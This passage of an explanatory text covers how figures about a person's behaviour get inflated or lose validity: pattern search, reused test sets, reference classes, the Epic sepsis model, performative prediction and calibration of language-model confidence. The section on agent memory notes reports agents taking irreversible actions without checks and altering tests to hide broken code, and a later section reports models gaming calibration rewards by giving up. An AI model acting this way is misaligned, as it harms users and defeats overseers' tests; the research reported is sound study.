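In Efron's experiment with two measurements and 14 cases, the optimism (the amount by which the figure was too high) averaged 9.6 points over 100 trials. Cross-validation estimates of it averaged 9.1 points, but their standard deviation was 7.3, so any single estimate could be far off. Bootstrap estimates averaged 8.0 points, with a standard deviation of only 2.8. With five measurements, however, the optimism was 18.4 points and the bootstrap estimate was only 10.3.

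A bootstrap sample contains about 63.2% of the original cases, on average. Efron's ".632 estimator" therefore weights the error rate on the cases missing from the samples by 0.632 and the apparent error rate by 0.368. It did best in the experiments, though Efron thought its justification was weak and its success was possibly a fluke. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) later reported that the root-mean-square error of a refined version was typically about 80% of cross-validation's.

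These methods correct only for the steps they repeat. If the assistant chose "before noon" after looking at all of Ana's messages, leaving one message out of the final count doesn't correct for that choice.

### Picking the best of many

Suppose an assistant has 100 patterns, each truly right 60% of the time, and checks each on 50 cases. A pattern's observed hit rate has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest observed hit rate should be about 60 + 2.5 × 6.9 = 77%.

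The exact calculation agrees. If q is the chance that one pattern gets at least k cases right, the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰:

| Correct out of 50 | Chance for one pattern | Chance that at least one of 100 does as well |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (72%) | 5.4% | 99.6% |
| 38 (76%) | 1.3% | 74% |
| 40 (80%) | 0.2% | 20% |
| 42 (84%) | 0.02% | 2% |

The winner's average score is 38.4 out of 50, or 77%, which is the sum of the last column's chances for every k from 1 to 50. On 50 new cases, its expected score is 30, or 60%, the same as for any other pattern in the set.

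The excess depends on how many patterns are compared and how many cases each has. With 50 cases per pattern, the best of 10 would appear right about 70% of the time, and the best of 1,000 about 81%. With 500 cases per pattern, the best of 100 would appear right only about 65% of the time. If some patterns really are better than others, the one with the highest figure is more likely to be one of the better ones, but its figure is still too high on average because luck helped put it first.

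### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to search for patterns in one part of the data and take the figures from another, but this leaves less data for each step. If the assistant splits each pattern's 50 cases evenly, it has only 25 to search with, and a figure based on the other 25 has a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

Correcting for the number of patterns tried uses all the data but requires stronger evidence for each pattern. Suppose the base rate is 60% and the assistant should keep only patterns that beat it. At the usual 5% level, a pattern tested alone needs 37 correct predictions out of 50, but there is a 94% chance that at least one of 100 useless patterns will reach that score. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by 100, which raises the requirement to 42. A genuine pattern with a hit rate of 75% then passes only 9% of the time, compared with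 64% without the correction.

Shrinkage is easy to compute, but its effect depends on the prior. Laplace smoothing lowers 38 out of 50 only from 76% to 75%. Webb (2007), in *Discovering Significant Patterns*, objects that such methods ignore the size of the search. A prior fitted to all 100 patterns would do better here, because their results cluster around 60%, but it would also lower the figure for a pattern that really was exceptional.

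Webb tested the split and the correction on 100 sets of random data. Each set had 10,000 records of 100 unrelated yes-or-no variables, so every rule's true hit rate was 50%. A rule-finding program searched each set for the 1,000 rules that departed furthest from what chance would predict. It found 1,000 every time, even when each rule had to pass a significance test at the 5% level. The rules' hit rates averaged 54% and went as high as 62%. The program found none once Webb corrected for the 12.3 billion rules it could have chosen. No rule passed either when Webb searched half the records and tested the results on the other half.

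To measure what the remedies miss, Webb planted 40 real rules, each with a single condition. With 250 records, the corrected test found 31 of them on average. When the program could also consider rules with up to five conditions, the correction became stricter and the average fell to 27. With 16,000 records, the test found all 40 in both cases. Subtler rules need far more data. In another experiment, where 83 true rules came from one interaction among five variables, the corrected test found almost none of them in 1,000 records and about 82 in 64,000.

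Results on real data were mixed. The program listed more than 100,000 rules from records of insurance customers, and neither remedy accepted more than 78. That search covered only rules whose condition and prediction both held for at least 96% of customers. A wider search had found more than 155,000 rules that passed the corrected test when Webb stopped the search, so a strict correction can still leave many rules to report. The split accepted the most rules in seven of ten data sets, and the corrected test did in the other three. The split also needs a correction, but only for the candidates that reach the second half of the data. Without a split, the correction has to cover every pattern the search could have returned, including those it never formally tested.

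A pattern can pass such a test and still have an inaccurate figure. On 25 held-out cases, a pattern needs at least 20 correct to beat a base rate of 60% at the 5% level. Every pattern that passes therefore shows at least 80%, including any whose true rate is 75%. To get a fair figure, the assistant needs another batch of cases that weren't used to decide whether to keep the pattern.

### How a held-out set wears out

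Suppose the assistant tests "before noon" on held-out messages, gets a disappointing result, changes the condition to "before eleven" and tests again on the same messages. The messages are no longer fully held-out, because the first result influenced the new wording. After enough revisions, the pattern also fits chance features of those messages. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), the excess in measured accuracy after i tests on the same N cases grows, in the worst case, like √(i/N), so four times as many tests can double it.

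Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how this can happen with a standard procedure. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no rule could be expected to do better than 50% on new records. They split the records in half, held one half out for testing, and looked for measurements that were related to the label in the same direction in both halves. A rule combining 500 of these measurements scored over 63% on both halves but about 50% on fresh data. The held-out half was useless for judging the rule because it had already been used to choose the measurements.

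Their remedy, *Thresholdout*, places a program between the analyst and the held-out data. For each pattern the analyst submits, it does the following:

1. It compares the pattern's figure on the discovery data with its figure on the held-out data.
2. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as four points plus a little random noise, it returns the discovery figure. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
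3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The analyst learns very little about the held-out cases from each answer, so can't easily fit a pattern to them. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out cases, as long as the number of patterns that fail the comparison grows more slowly than the square of the number of held-out cases. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, though its reported accuracy could be wrong by up to four points.

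By the formula in the proof, the guarantee requires about 1.4 million held-out cases for 100 questions, a maximum error of 10 points and 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues don't intend these values for direct use, and their experiment used 10,000 held-out records and looser settings. Even that is far more than an assistant will ever have for Ana, so the assistant would do better to use each new batch of messages once.

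### Why reused test sets did better than expected

Machine-learning researchers have used the same public test sets for years, choosing new models partly by how earlier ones scored. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited contests run by the company Kaggle as clear evidence of harm, because entries often scored worse on a final, unused test set than on the one used for the public leaderboard.

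Later replications found less harm from reusing test data. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new photographs for a popular image-recognition test, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a wide range of models. The newest models lost less than older ones, whereas if reuse had been the cause they should have lost most, because their designers had the most past results to learn from. The researchers repeated this for ImageNet, a larger collection, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). The models kept almost exactly the same order, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The researchers attributed the drops mainly to small differences between the old and new photographs.

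Kaggle's contests gave a cleaner comparison, because the organisers had set aside unused cases of the same kind. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a follow-up study of about a hundred contests found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Part of the explanation may be that tests with many possible answers are harder to overfit, as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues. The size of the test set also matters. If 1,000 models were all truly right 75% of the time, the best would appear only about 0.6 points too accurate on ImageNet's 50,000 test images, compared with 21 points for the best of 1,000 patterns checked on 50 cases each. The good record of large test sets is therefore little reason to trust figures from an assistant that keeps reusing a few dozen messages.

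More recent findings are mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches that try many settings of a learning program and keep whichever scores best on validation data. About 60% of the searches showed no harm from this, but the rest did. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a more direct problem. Across 20 tests, some language models could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that weren't in the prompt, so those test outcomes hadn't been held out from them. Scoring those questions as zero substantially lowered some models' results and changed the models' ranking.

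### A language model reading one log

The same is true when a language model reads a whole activity log, proposes a pattern and states its accuracy from that log. Suppose it writes that Ana answers morning messages within the hour 80% of the time. Even if it counted correctly, the 80% is an apparent accuracy. The model chose noon as the end of the morning, rather than ten or one o'clock, after processing all of Ana's reply times. It also chose this pattern over many other possible patterns about her or her colleagues.

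The number of possible patterns grows quickly. Twenty people, ten times of day, six choices of weekday (any day, or one of five) and five kinds of behaviour make 6,000. If each pattern had a 50% chance of being right in each of 20 cases, about 35 would be right at least 16 times, enough to match Ana's record in March. A model that reported the ten best would show at least 80% accuracy for each, although none would predict better than a coin toss.

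A conventional rule-finding program can calculate how many patterns it searched and correct for that number. The same correction isn't possible for a language model, because nobody knows how many patterns it has in effect compared before writing one down. Asking the model to check its pattern against the same log may catch a counting mistake, but can't remove the upward bias that comes from having picked the pattern from that log. The problem is smaller when the question is chosen before looking at the log. If a user who hasn't seen the log asks how often Ana answers before noon, a correct count is a fair estimate for the period it covers.

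The program that supplies the log can solve the problem by withholding part of it. The model reads the messages from March and proposes the pattern, and the program stores the exact wording. The figure then comes from a simple count from April to June, here 80 out of 100. If the model then reads those results and changes "noon" to "eleven", the figure for the new version must come from messages that arrive in July or later.

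## When a correct figure fails in a new setting

Even a figure counted on fresh messages, and so free of the inflation that comes from searching for patterns, describes only the months and circumstances of the count. Ana's 80% was right from April to June. If she answers only 70% of her morning messages within the hour in the autumn, the assistant may have counted correctly in the spring, and there are four possible causes:

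| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| A different mix of cases | Ana has more morning meetings, but is as quick as ever when free |
| A change in the behaviour | She has become slower at answering, even when free |
| Lost scope | The assistant applies a figure from working days to holidays as well |
| The effect of the prediction | She has learned of the note and stopped hurrying |

### More meetings or slower replies

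Suppose 75% of Ana's morning messages in the spring arrived when she was free and the rest arrived during meetings. Her rates of 90% when free and 50% in meetings then give an overall rate of 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80%. In the autumn, half the messages arrive during meetings, and the same two rates give 70%. An assistant that had stored both rates could have predicted the drop from her calendar, while one that had stored only "80%" would have to learn of it from her replies.

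If her meetings stay the same but she answers only 77% of messages when free, the overall rate is again about 70%. Her calendar gives no sign of this change, which shows up only in her recent replies. Splitting the autumn messages by whether her calendar showed her as free reveals which of the two changes occurred.

A fall from 80% to 70% takes about four months of messages to detect reliably. The assistant could react sooner by counting only the latest month, but that figure would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

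### Which figure belongs to a holiday Monday?

In another quarter, Ana's morning messages might divide like this:

| Mornings | Messages | Answered within the hour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Weekdays | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Weekends | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Holidays | 10 | 4 | 40% |

Five of the ten holiday messages arrived on weekdays. When the assistant writes to Ana on a holiday Monday, it could use the 80% figure for all mornings, the 95% figure for weekdays or the 40% figure for holidays. All three figures were calculated correctly.

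Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. An event belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which one is used. Many think the problem refutes the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that the main rival views, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, have versions of the same problem. So even if the 80% is called a degree of belief, the assistant still has to choose which mornings to base it on.

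A common rule is to use the narrowest class with enough cases. This rules out 80%, because weekdays and holidays are both narrower than all mornings, but it doesn't settle whether to use 95% or 40%, because neither class contains the other. The class inside both, weekday holidays, has only five cases. From the totals alone, Ana's rate there could be from 20% to 80%. She answered at least one of the five promptly, because she was late with only four weekday messages, and at most four, because she answered only four holiday messages promptly. With the individual messages, the assistant could count the prompt answers, but two out of five, for example, would give a 95% Wilson interval of 12% to 77%.

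Most people would choose something near 40%, because a day off gives Ana a reason to ignore her messages, even on a Monday. That choice depends on knowing why people answer messages, information that isn't in the counts.

Occasionally, the totals settle an individual case. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 10 of whom paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he didn't pay seems to be 99% if we treat him as a spectator, 10% as a Scout and 33% as a Canadian. But nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven, and only ten people paid, so Alfred, the only person in both groups, must have paid.

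### Multicalibration and its data cost

*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids choosing one class by requiring figures to be right on average in every class on a list, even where the classes overlap. If f(e) is the stated figure for a case e, F(e) is the outcome (1 or 0) and ε is the tolerated error, then for every class S on the list

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(e) \mid e \in S] - \mathbb{E}[F(e) \mid e \in S]\,\big| \leq \varepsilon$$

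The list can include classes such as "all cases given 80%", which add ordinary calibration to the requirement.

A program can meet the requirement by repeated correction:

1. Compare the average figure in each class with the observed frequency.
2. If they differ by more than ε, shift every figure in that class by the difference, keeping it between 0 and 1.
3. Repeat until every class passes.

The procedure must end, because each shift lowers the Brier score by at least the squared difference times the class's share of all cases, and the score can't fall below zero.

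In Ana's case, with a tolerance of five points, the program starts at 80% for every morning. It raises weekdays to 95% and lowers weekends to 20%. Its figures for the ten holiday messages then average 57.5% against an actual 40%, so it subtracts 17.5 points from each. Every class in the table now passes, and a holiday Monday gets 77.5%. If the program corrects holidays first, then weekdays, then weekends, it needs two further corrections and ends with about 69% for a holiday Monday. Both sets of figures pass every check, but either could be far from Ana's real rate on weekday holidays, because that class isn't on the list.

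A longer list of classes requires few extra cases, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes. Rare classes and small tolerances require many more. Weekday holidays account for 5% of Ana's morning messages, so the assistant would have to collect about 20 messages to get one that helps with that class.

Two models that pass the same checks can still disagree, but Roth and Tolbert show how to use the disagreement to improve them. A program collects the cases where one model's figure is more than ε above the other's. The models' average figures for those cases also differ by more than ε, so at least one model's average is more than ε/2 from the true frequency. The program corrects that model and repeats the comparison. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 800 rounds and 34,000 cases would be enough for two models with Brier scores of at most 0.1 to agree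 to within five points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence.

A hospital system predicting readmissions can collect that many cases, but Ana would take about 85 years to receive 34,000 morning messages. Pooling many people's messages would be faster, but the figures would be right on average for groups of people, not necessarily for Ana. The guarantee also allows 77.5% and 69% to disagree, because the disagreement affects only 5% of her messages. Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for any single prediction.

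### Confidence as a remembered hit rate

People may choose a reference class without noticing when they judge how sure they are. According to Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, confidence in an answer is often a remembered hit rate. Asked which of two German cities has more inhabitants, a person goes through these steps:

1. Try to recall the populations. If this works, answer with 100% confidence.
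2. Otherwise, think of a cue related to size, starting with the most reliable, such as having a football team in the top national league.
3. If the cue doesn't distinguish the two cities, try another.
4. Choose the city that the first usable cue favours, and give the cue's *validity* as the confidence. This is the share of pairs, among those the cue distinguishes, in which it picks the larger city.
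5. If no cue works, guess and say 50%.

A cue's validity can be correct for cities in general but much too high for the cities in a quiz. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the football cue had a validity of 91% in the 1988/89 season. Someone who had learned this from experience would be well calibrated on randomly chosen pairs of these cities. But quiz writers like questions on which the obvious cue fails. For example, almost everyone answers wrongly when asked whether New York or Rome is farther north.

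To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz every pairing of 25 randomly drawn cities, along with 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. They repeated the experiment with 97 other students and 21 cities:

| Questions | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random city pairs, first experiment | 70.8% | 71.7% |
| General knowledge, first experiment | 66.7% | 52.9% |
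| Random city pairs, second experiment | 78.1% | 75.3% |
| General knowledge, second experiment | 71.6% | 56.2% |

Average overconfidence nearly disappeared with random pairs, but errors in both directions remained. In the first experiment, students were underconfident at the low end of the confidence scale and overconfident at the top, where 90.8% of the answers they were 100% sure of were right.

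One objection is that the two sets of questions covered different subjects. Gigerenzer and colleagues therefore picked 50 of the city questions to match the difficulty of the general-knowledge questions, and found the same overconfidence. This shows that the subject wasn't responsible, but not whether selection or difficulty was. Picking questions that many people get wrong lowers the share of correct answers, so confidence will tend to look too high whatever its source.

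Other experiments better separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of how questions are selected. Ronis and Yates found that people were right less often about coming basketball games than about general knowledge, yet were less overconfident about the games. If difficulty alone caused overconfidence, the games should have produced more of it. Gigerenzer and colleagues' explanation is that nobody can select games in advance for their surprising results.

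The answer scale might also have caused the overconfidence, because it ran only from 50% to 100%. In the second experiment, about half the students could answer anywhere from 0% to 100%. They gave figures below 50% for only 1.1% of their answers, and their overconfidence was about the same.

A wider dispute concerned how people judge frequencies. After each block of 50 questions in the first experiment, students estimated how many they had answered correctly. For general knowledge, their estimates were on average only about one too low, although their confidence in single answers was about 14 points too high. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, used the distinction between single cases and frequencies to argue that most supposed errors in probabilistic reasoning don't violate probability theory. Critics replied that frequency judgments also have large, systematic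 biases.

The Konstanz results partly support that reply. On random city pairs, the students underestimated how many questions they had answered correctly by about nine out of 50. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute this to the students expecting an ordinary quiz with its usual share of tricky questions, and they agree that frequency judgments can be miscalibrated for the same reason as confidence. The choice of questions accounts for most of the overconfidence in these experiments, but the students knew the subject well, so the results don't show that people accurately remember validities for subjects they rarely meet.

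The same selection can happen with Ana's note. If her colleagues consult the assistant only when they suspect she is busy, the note's 80% figure will be too high for the mornings they ask about, even if it is right for her mornings overall.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have tested whether a developer's figures hold for their own patients. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model in 2018 that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis.

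They measured the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (2026) gives two results from the study that an AUC doesn't measure: the model identified 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its warnings were correct.

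In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins, based on billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and of little clinical use. The two sets of figures therefore measured different predictions, just as two people would measure different things if only one of them counted Ana's automatic replies as answers.

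Timing also matters, because a warning is of little use once doctors have recognised the illness. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured an AUC of 0.62 when they included some predictions made after that point. Without those predictions, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

The mix of patients also affected the results. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations of the model's first version.

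Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had made this adjustment. For each system, they found the score at which warnings would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

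| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Hit rate of warnings at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

These AUCs are in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version. The old version scored only 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. But a threshold chosen at one site can't be relied on at another, even after local adjustment. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. The hit rates are low partly because sepsis is rare, but they are several times the base rate at every site.

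### Notes that lose their scope

A hospital can look up a model's definition of sepsis, but an AI agent writing a note in its own words may leave out the circumstances that made the note true. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users ask agents to stop requesting confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. An agent could turn "Go ahead, no need to check with me" into a note saying not to ask for confirmation before taking actions. A language model compared 599 notes with the instructions behind them on a five-level scale of breadth. It rated 93.0% of them as broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average.

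Liang and colleagues separate overbroad writing from overbroad use by comparing three sets of situations. If H is the original interaction, m the note and π the agent, then

- sc(H) contains the situations in which H justifies the learned behaviour;
- sc(m) contains the situations that the note's wording covers;
- sc_π(m) contains the situations in which the agent acts on the note.

A note m is overbroad when sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H). An action in situation x is unjustified when x is in sc_π(m) but not in sc(H). In that case, the agent has either followed an overbroad note, if x is in sc(m), or gone beyond what the note says, if it isn't.

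Suppose the assistant calculated Ana's 80% only from ordinary working days. If it wrote "before noon, she answers within the hour" and relied on this on a holiday Monday, the note was too broad, and better wording would have prevented the error. If it had written "before noon on working days" and still relied on the note that Monday, it applied the note to a day it didn't cover, which better wording would not have prevented.

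Overbroad notes had large effects when Liang and colleagues tested agents on simulated high-stakes tasks, such as routing a $1.2 million payment run. Without memory, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took an irreversible action without the necessary check in less than 1% of runs. With their own notes about the chores, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. With the full transcript instead, the rates ranged from 10% to 60%. A transcript is the original interaction and can't itself be overbroad, so these errors came from the agents applying it too broadly. The researchers designed the tasks to expose this failure, so the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary work.

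The ratings of breadth didn't consistently predict how often agents acted unsafely. Reading the notes is therefore not enough to find the dangerous ones.

Another experiment shows how a perfect record can mislead. Agents spent ten sessions repairing outdated software tests for code that was correct, and many wrote in their notes that they should update a test when it disagrees with the code. The notes contained no accuracy figure, but a count would have given this rule ten successes out of ten. The agents then faced 50 cases in which the test was right and the code was broken, for example in an access check. Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault in 82% of the runs where it had its own notes, compared with 3% of the runs without memory. Ten more sessions with outdated tests would have improved the rule's record without revealing that it fails when the code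 is wrong.

### When the figure changes the behaviour

Acting on a prediction can change whether it comes true, which researchers call *performative prediction*. Suppose Ana learns that the office promises clients a reply from her within the hour. She doesn't want people to take this for granted, so she starts putting some replies off, and the higher the stored figure, the more she puts off. If p is the stored figure and q(p) is her resulting hit rate, her reaction might be

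$$q(p) = 0.8 - 0.25p$$

A stored 80% then lowers her rate to 60%. The old count was correct, and held-out messages from before she knew of the note would confirm it, but it is now 20 points too high. If the assistant recounts and stores 60%, she relaxes a little and her rate rises to 65%. Storing 65% brings it to about 64%, where it settles. This is the *stable point*, a figure that is right given its own effects:

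$$p^* = q(p^*) \qquad \text{here} \quad p^* = \frac{0.8}{1.25} = 0.64$$

Recounting reaches the stable point here because each point on the figure changes Ana's rate by only a quarter of a point. If she reacted five times as strongly, by 1.25 points for each point, a stored 80% would drive her rate down to zero, and a stored 0% would bring it back to 80%. The assistant's stored figure would alternate between the two, even though 36% would be stable.

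There can also be more than one stable point. Suppose Ana likes having a good reputation and answers 90% of messages promptly as long as her figure is at least 75%, but stops trying below that and answers only 50% promptly. Both 90% and 50% are then stable. A figure that starts at 80% will rise to 90%, and one that starts at 70% will fall to 50%. Both final figures will be well calibrated, even though the low figure helped cause the slow replies.

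The sepsis studies face a similar difficulty. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, among other criteria. A warning may prompt those orders and so appear correct. The researchers thought this effect was probably limited, because the rate of sepsis hadn't changed from earlier years and the hospitals were already using warnings from the old version. A warning could also appear wrong if it led to early treatment that prevented the organ damage the definition requires.

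Running a model silently, so that nobody sees its warnings, removes both effects. The hospitals ran the old version this way after the switch, but they couldn't silence both versions because they relied on the warnings for patient care. The assistant could easily keep its note about Ana private for a few months and count her replies. It would then measure 80%, her rate when nobody acts on the note, but anyone planning to make promises based on the note needs the 64% figure.

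## Figures that language models put on people's behaviour

When a language model writes a note about someone's behaviour, it probably also supplies any confidence figure in the note, so an 80% may not come from a count. Researchers have checked such figures against correct answers to questions, people's opinions of statements about themselves, and records of what people did. Only the comparison with records shows whether a figure predicts behaviour.

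### How a program gets a figure from a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. A program can turn these *token probabilities* into a figure. Suppose the assistant prompts the model to write "1" if Ana will answer within the hour and "0" if she won't. If the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "1" and 0.15 to "0", the program ignores all other tokens and calculates 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 80%. The method works best for one-token answers. If the model can also write "yes", "probably" or "within the hour", the probability of a quick reply is split among these wordings, and no single one shows the total. Outside programs also can't access the token probabilities of most leading commercial models.

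A *stated confidence* is a number that the model writes in its answer because the instructions ask for one. This works with any model, but the number is generated text, and the model may not have counted anything to produce it.

The third method uses a *separate predictor*, usually a much smaller statistical program that a developer trains on logged outcomes. It can take the language model's confidence as one input, along with facts such as Ana's past reply rate, and it learns how often similar predictions came true. Unlike a language model, it can't produce a figure without a log of outcomes.

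### From asking for a number to training for it

Most early research concerned questions with known answers. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that language models have some ability to judge how likely their answers are to be right, as Li, Zhao and colleagues recount in *CONF-PROFILE* (2025). In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that asking a model to state its confidence as a number could give better-calibrated figures than its token probabilities. They studied models tuned with human feedback, and their ranking isn't a general rule for today's models, because later training methods can change both kinds of figure.

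Many developers now train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the confidence the model states doesn't affect its reward. According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), such training should leave a model overconfident.

The remedy is to make the reward depend on the stated confidence too. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method of this kind that Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model gives an answer and a confidence, and the reward combines correctness with a proper score, such as the Brier score. If c is the stated confidence, the reward is

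$$\begin{cases} 1 - (1-c)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -c^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If the answer has a chance p of being right and the model states that chance as c, the average reward is p² − (c − p)². This is highest when c equals p, so the model does best by stating the true chance. The average reward is then p², so the model also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

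The balance between the two parts matters. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states 0% has a perfect Brier score, so a reward based on that score alone makes giving up worthwhile. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested this with small models. The last column below shows how a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did on hard questions after they had removed some of the documents needed to answer them:

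| Reward | Average for an honest try with a 40% chance | Deliberate wrong answer at 0% | Hard questions right after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.40 | 0 | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | −0.24 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.16 | 0 | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | −0.08 | 0 | 9.6% |

With the doubled Brier score, a model scores better by giving up whenever its chance of being right is below one half. Accuracy on easy questions therefore fell much less, from 63% to 53%. Some of the models that gave up answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

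On a set of maths problems, training for correctness alone left the model overconfident, while adding the Brier score with equal weight made it well calibrated. Tan and colleagues found similar trends with two other small models, apart from one case in which many answers had the wrong format. *RL-ARC* (2026), a more recent method, also adds the Brier score to the reward for correctness, and uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its answer.

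A reward that depends on confidence does not necessarily encourage a model to state its confidence accurately. Li and colleagues trained a model to infer the age, occupation and other attributes of people who use the video platform Douyin. Because they had no correct labels for training, they used the model's most common answer, weighted by confidence, as the target. A match earned between 0.2 and 1 points, increasing with confidence, and a mismatch lost the same amount. If w is the number of points at stake and p is the chance of a match, the average reward is w(2p − 1). Whenever p is above one half, the model earns most by stating the highest confidence, whether p is 55% or 95%.

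The researchers foresaw this problem and took the weights from confidence scores fixed before this stage of training. They also tried letting the model set its own weights, and its scores quickly rose towards the top of the scale. They checked both versions against questionnaires from 1,000 people. With self-set weights, 61.9% of the top-scored predictions were right, compared with 61.4% of all predictions. With fixed weights, the shares were 77.1% and 64.8%. Even the fixed scores aren't probabilities, because the study's "calibration" only divides them into five groups of about equal size. A 5 marks the top fifth of the training examples, whatever share of them is right.

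Apart from the Douyin study, these experiments train a model to forecast whether its own answer is right. A developer could use the same rewards for forecasts about Ana, with her actual replies as the correct answers. Reinforcement learning wouldn't be necessary, because the office's log shows when Ana replied whatever the assistant predicted, so the developer can apply a scoring rule to each forecast directly. As *Narrow Decision Models* explains, reinforcement learning is the right tool when the only feedback is the result of the action the program chose. For example, if a program routes a message to the wrong department, the result doesn't show which department would have been right.

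### General User Models

The program that Shaikh and colleagues built to write sentences about a person from their screen is called a General User Model, or GUM. It uses stated confidence. One model turns screenshots into text, and a second, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, does the rest:

1. **Propose.** The model explains what the latest observations suggest about the user, writes a statement, and rates its support from 1 to 10. The program divides the rating by 10.
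2. **Retrieve.** The program searches for earlier statements with similar wording, favouring recent ones and avoiding near-duplicates. The model then sorts the results into identical, similar and unrelated.
3. **Revise.** The model reads the new and old statements with the observations behind them, rewrites them and gives a new rating.

In the researchers' example, the program detects the user switching between a paper and a video about ice cream. It writes "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing" and rates this 6. Later it writes "User messaged ice cream recipes to colleague during a meeting", also rated 6. The revised statement is "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a rating of 10.

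The model generates the 10 as a new number instead of calculating it with a formula. MYCIN's formula for independent evidence would combine two factors of 0.6 into 0.84. The new statement is also stronger than the old ones. Neither of them says that the user was distracted in the meeting, and two kinds of incident aren't enough to establish "regularly". The first author, whose screen it was, confirms liking ice cream recipes, so the statement may well be true. But the record doesn't show how often the distraction happens, and a rating of 10 becomes a probability of 1.0, which leaves no room for error.

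The rating is also evaluated as a probability, although the instructions make it closer to a weight of evidence. The model is told to rate how much evidence supports the statement and to be conservative, reserving 8 to 10 for explicit, direct evidence.

The program can also draw wrong conclusions from its evidence. One participant found statements with fairly high ratings that the program had based on a phishing email, as though the email described the participant's own interests.

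### What the 18 participants judged

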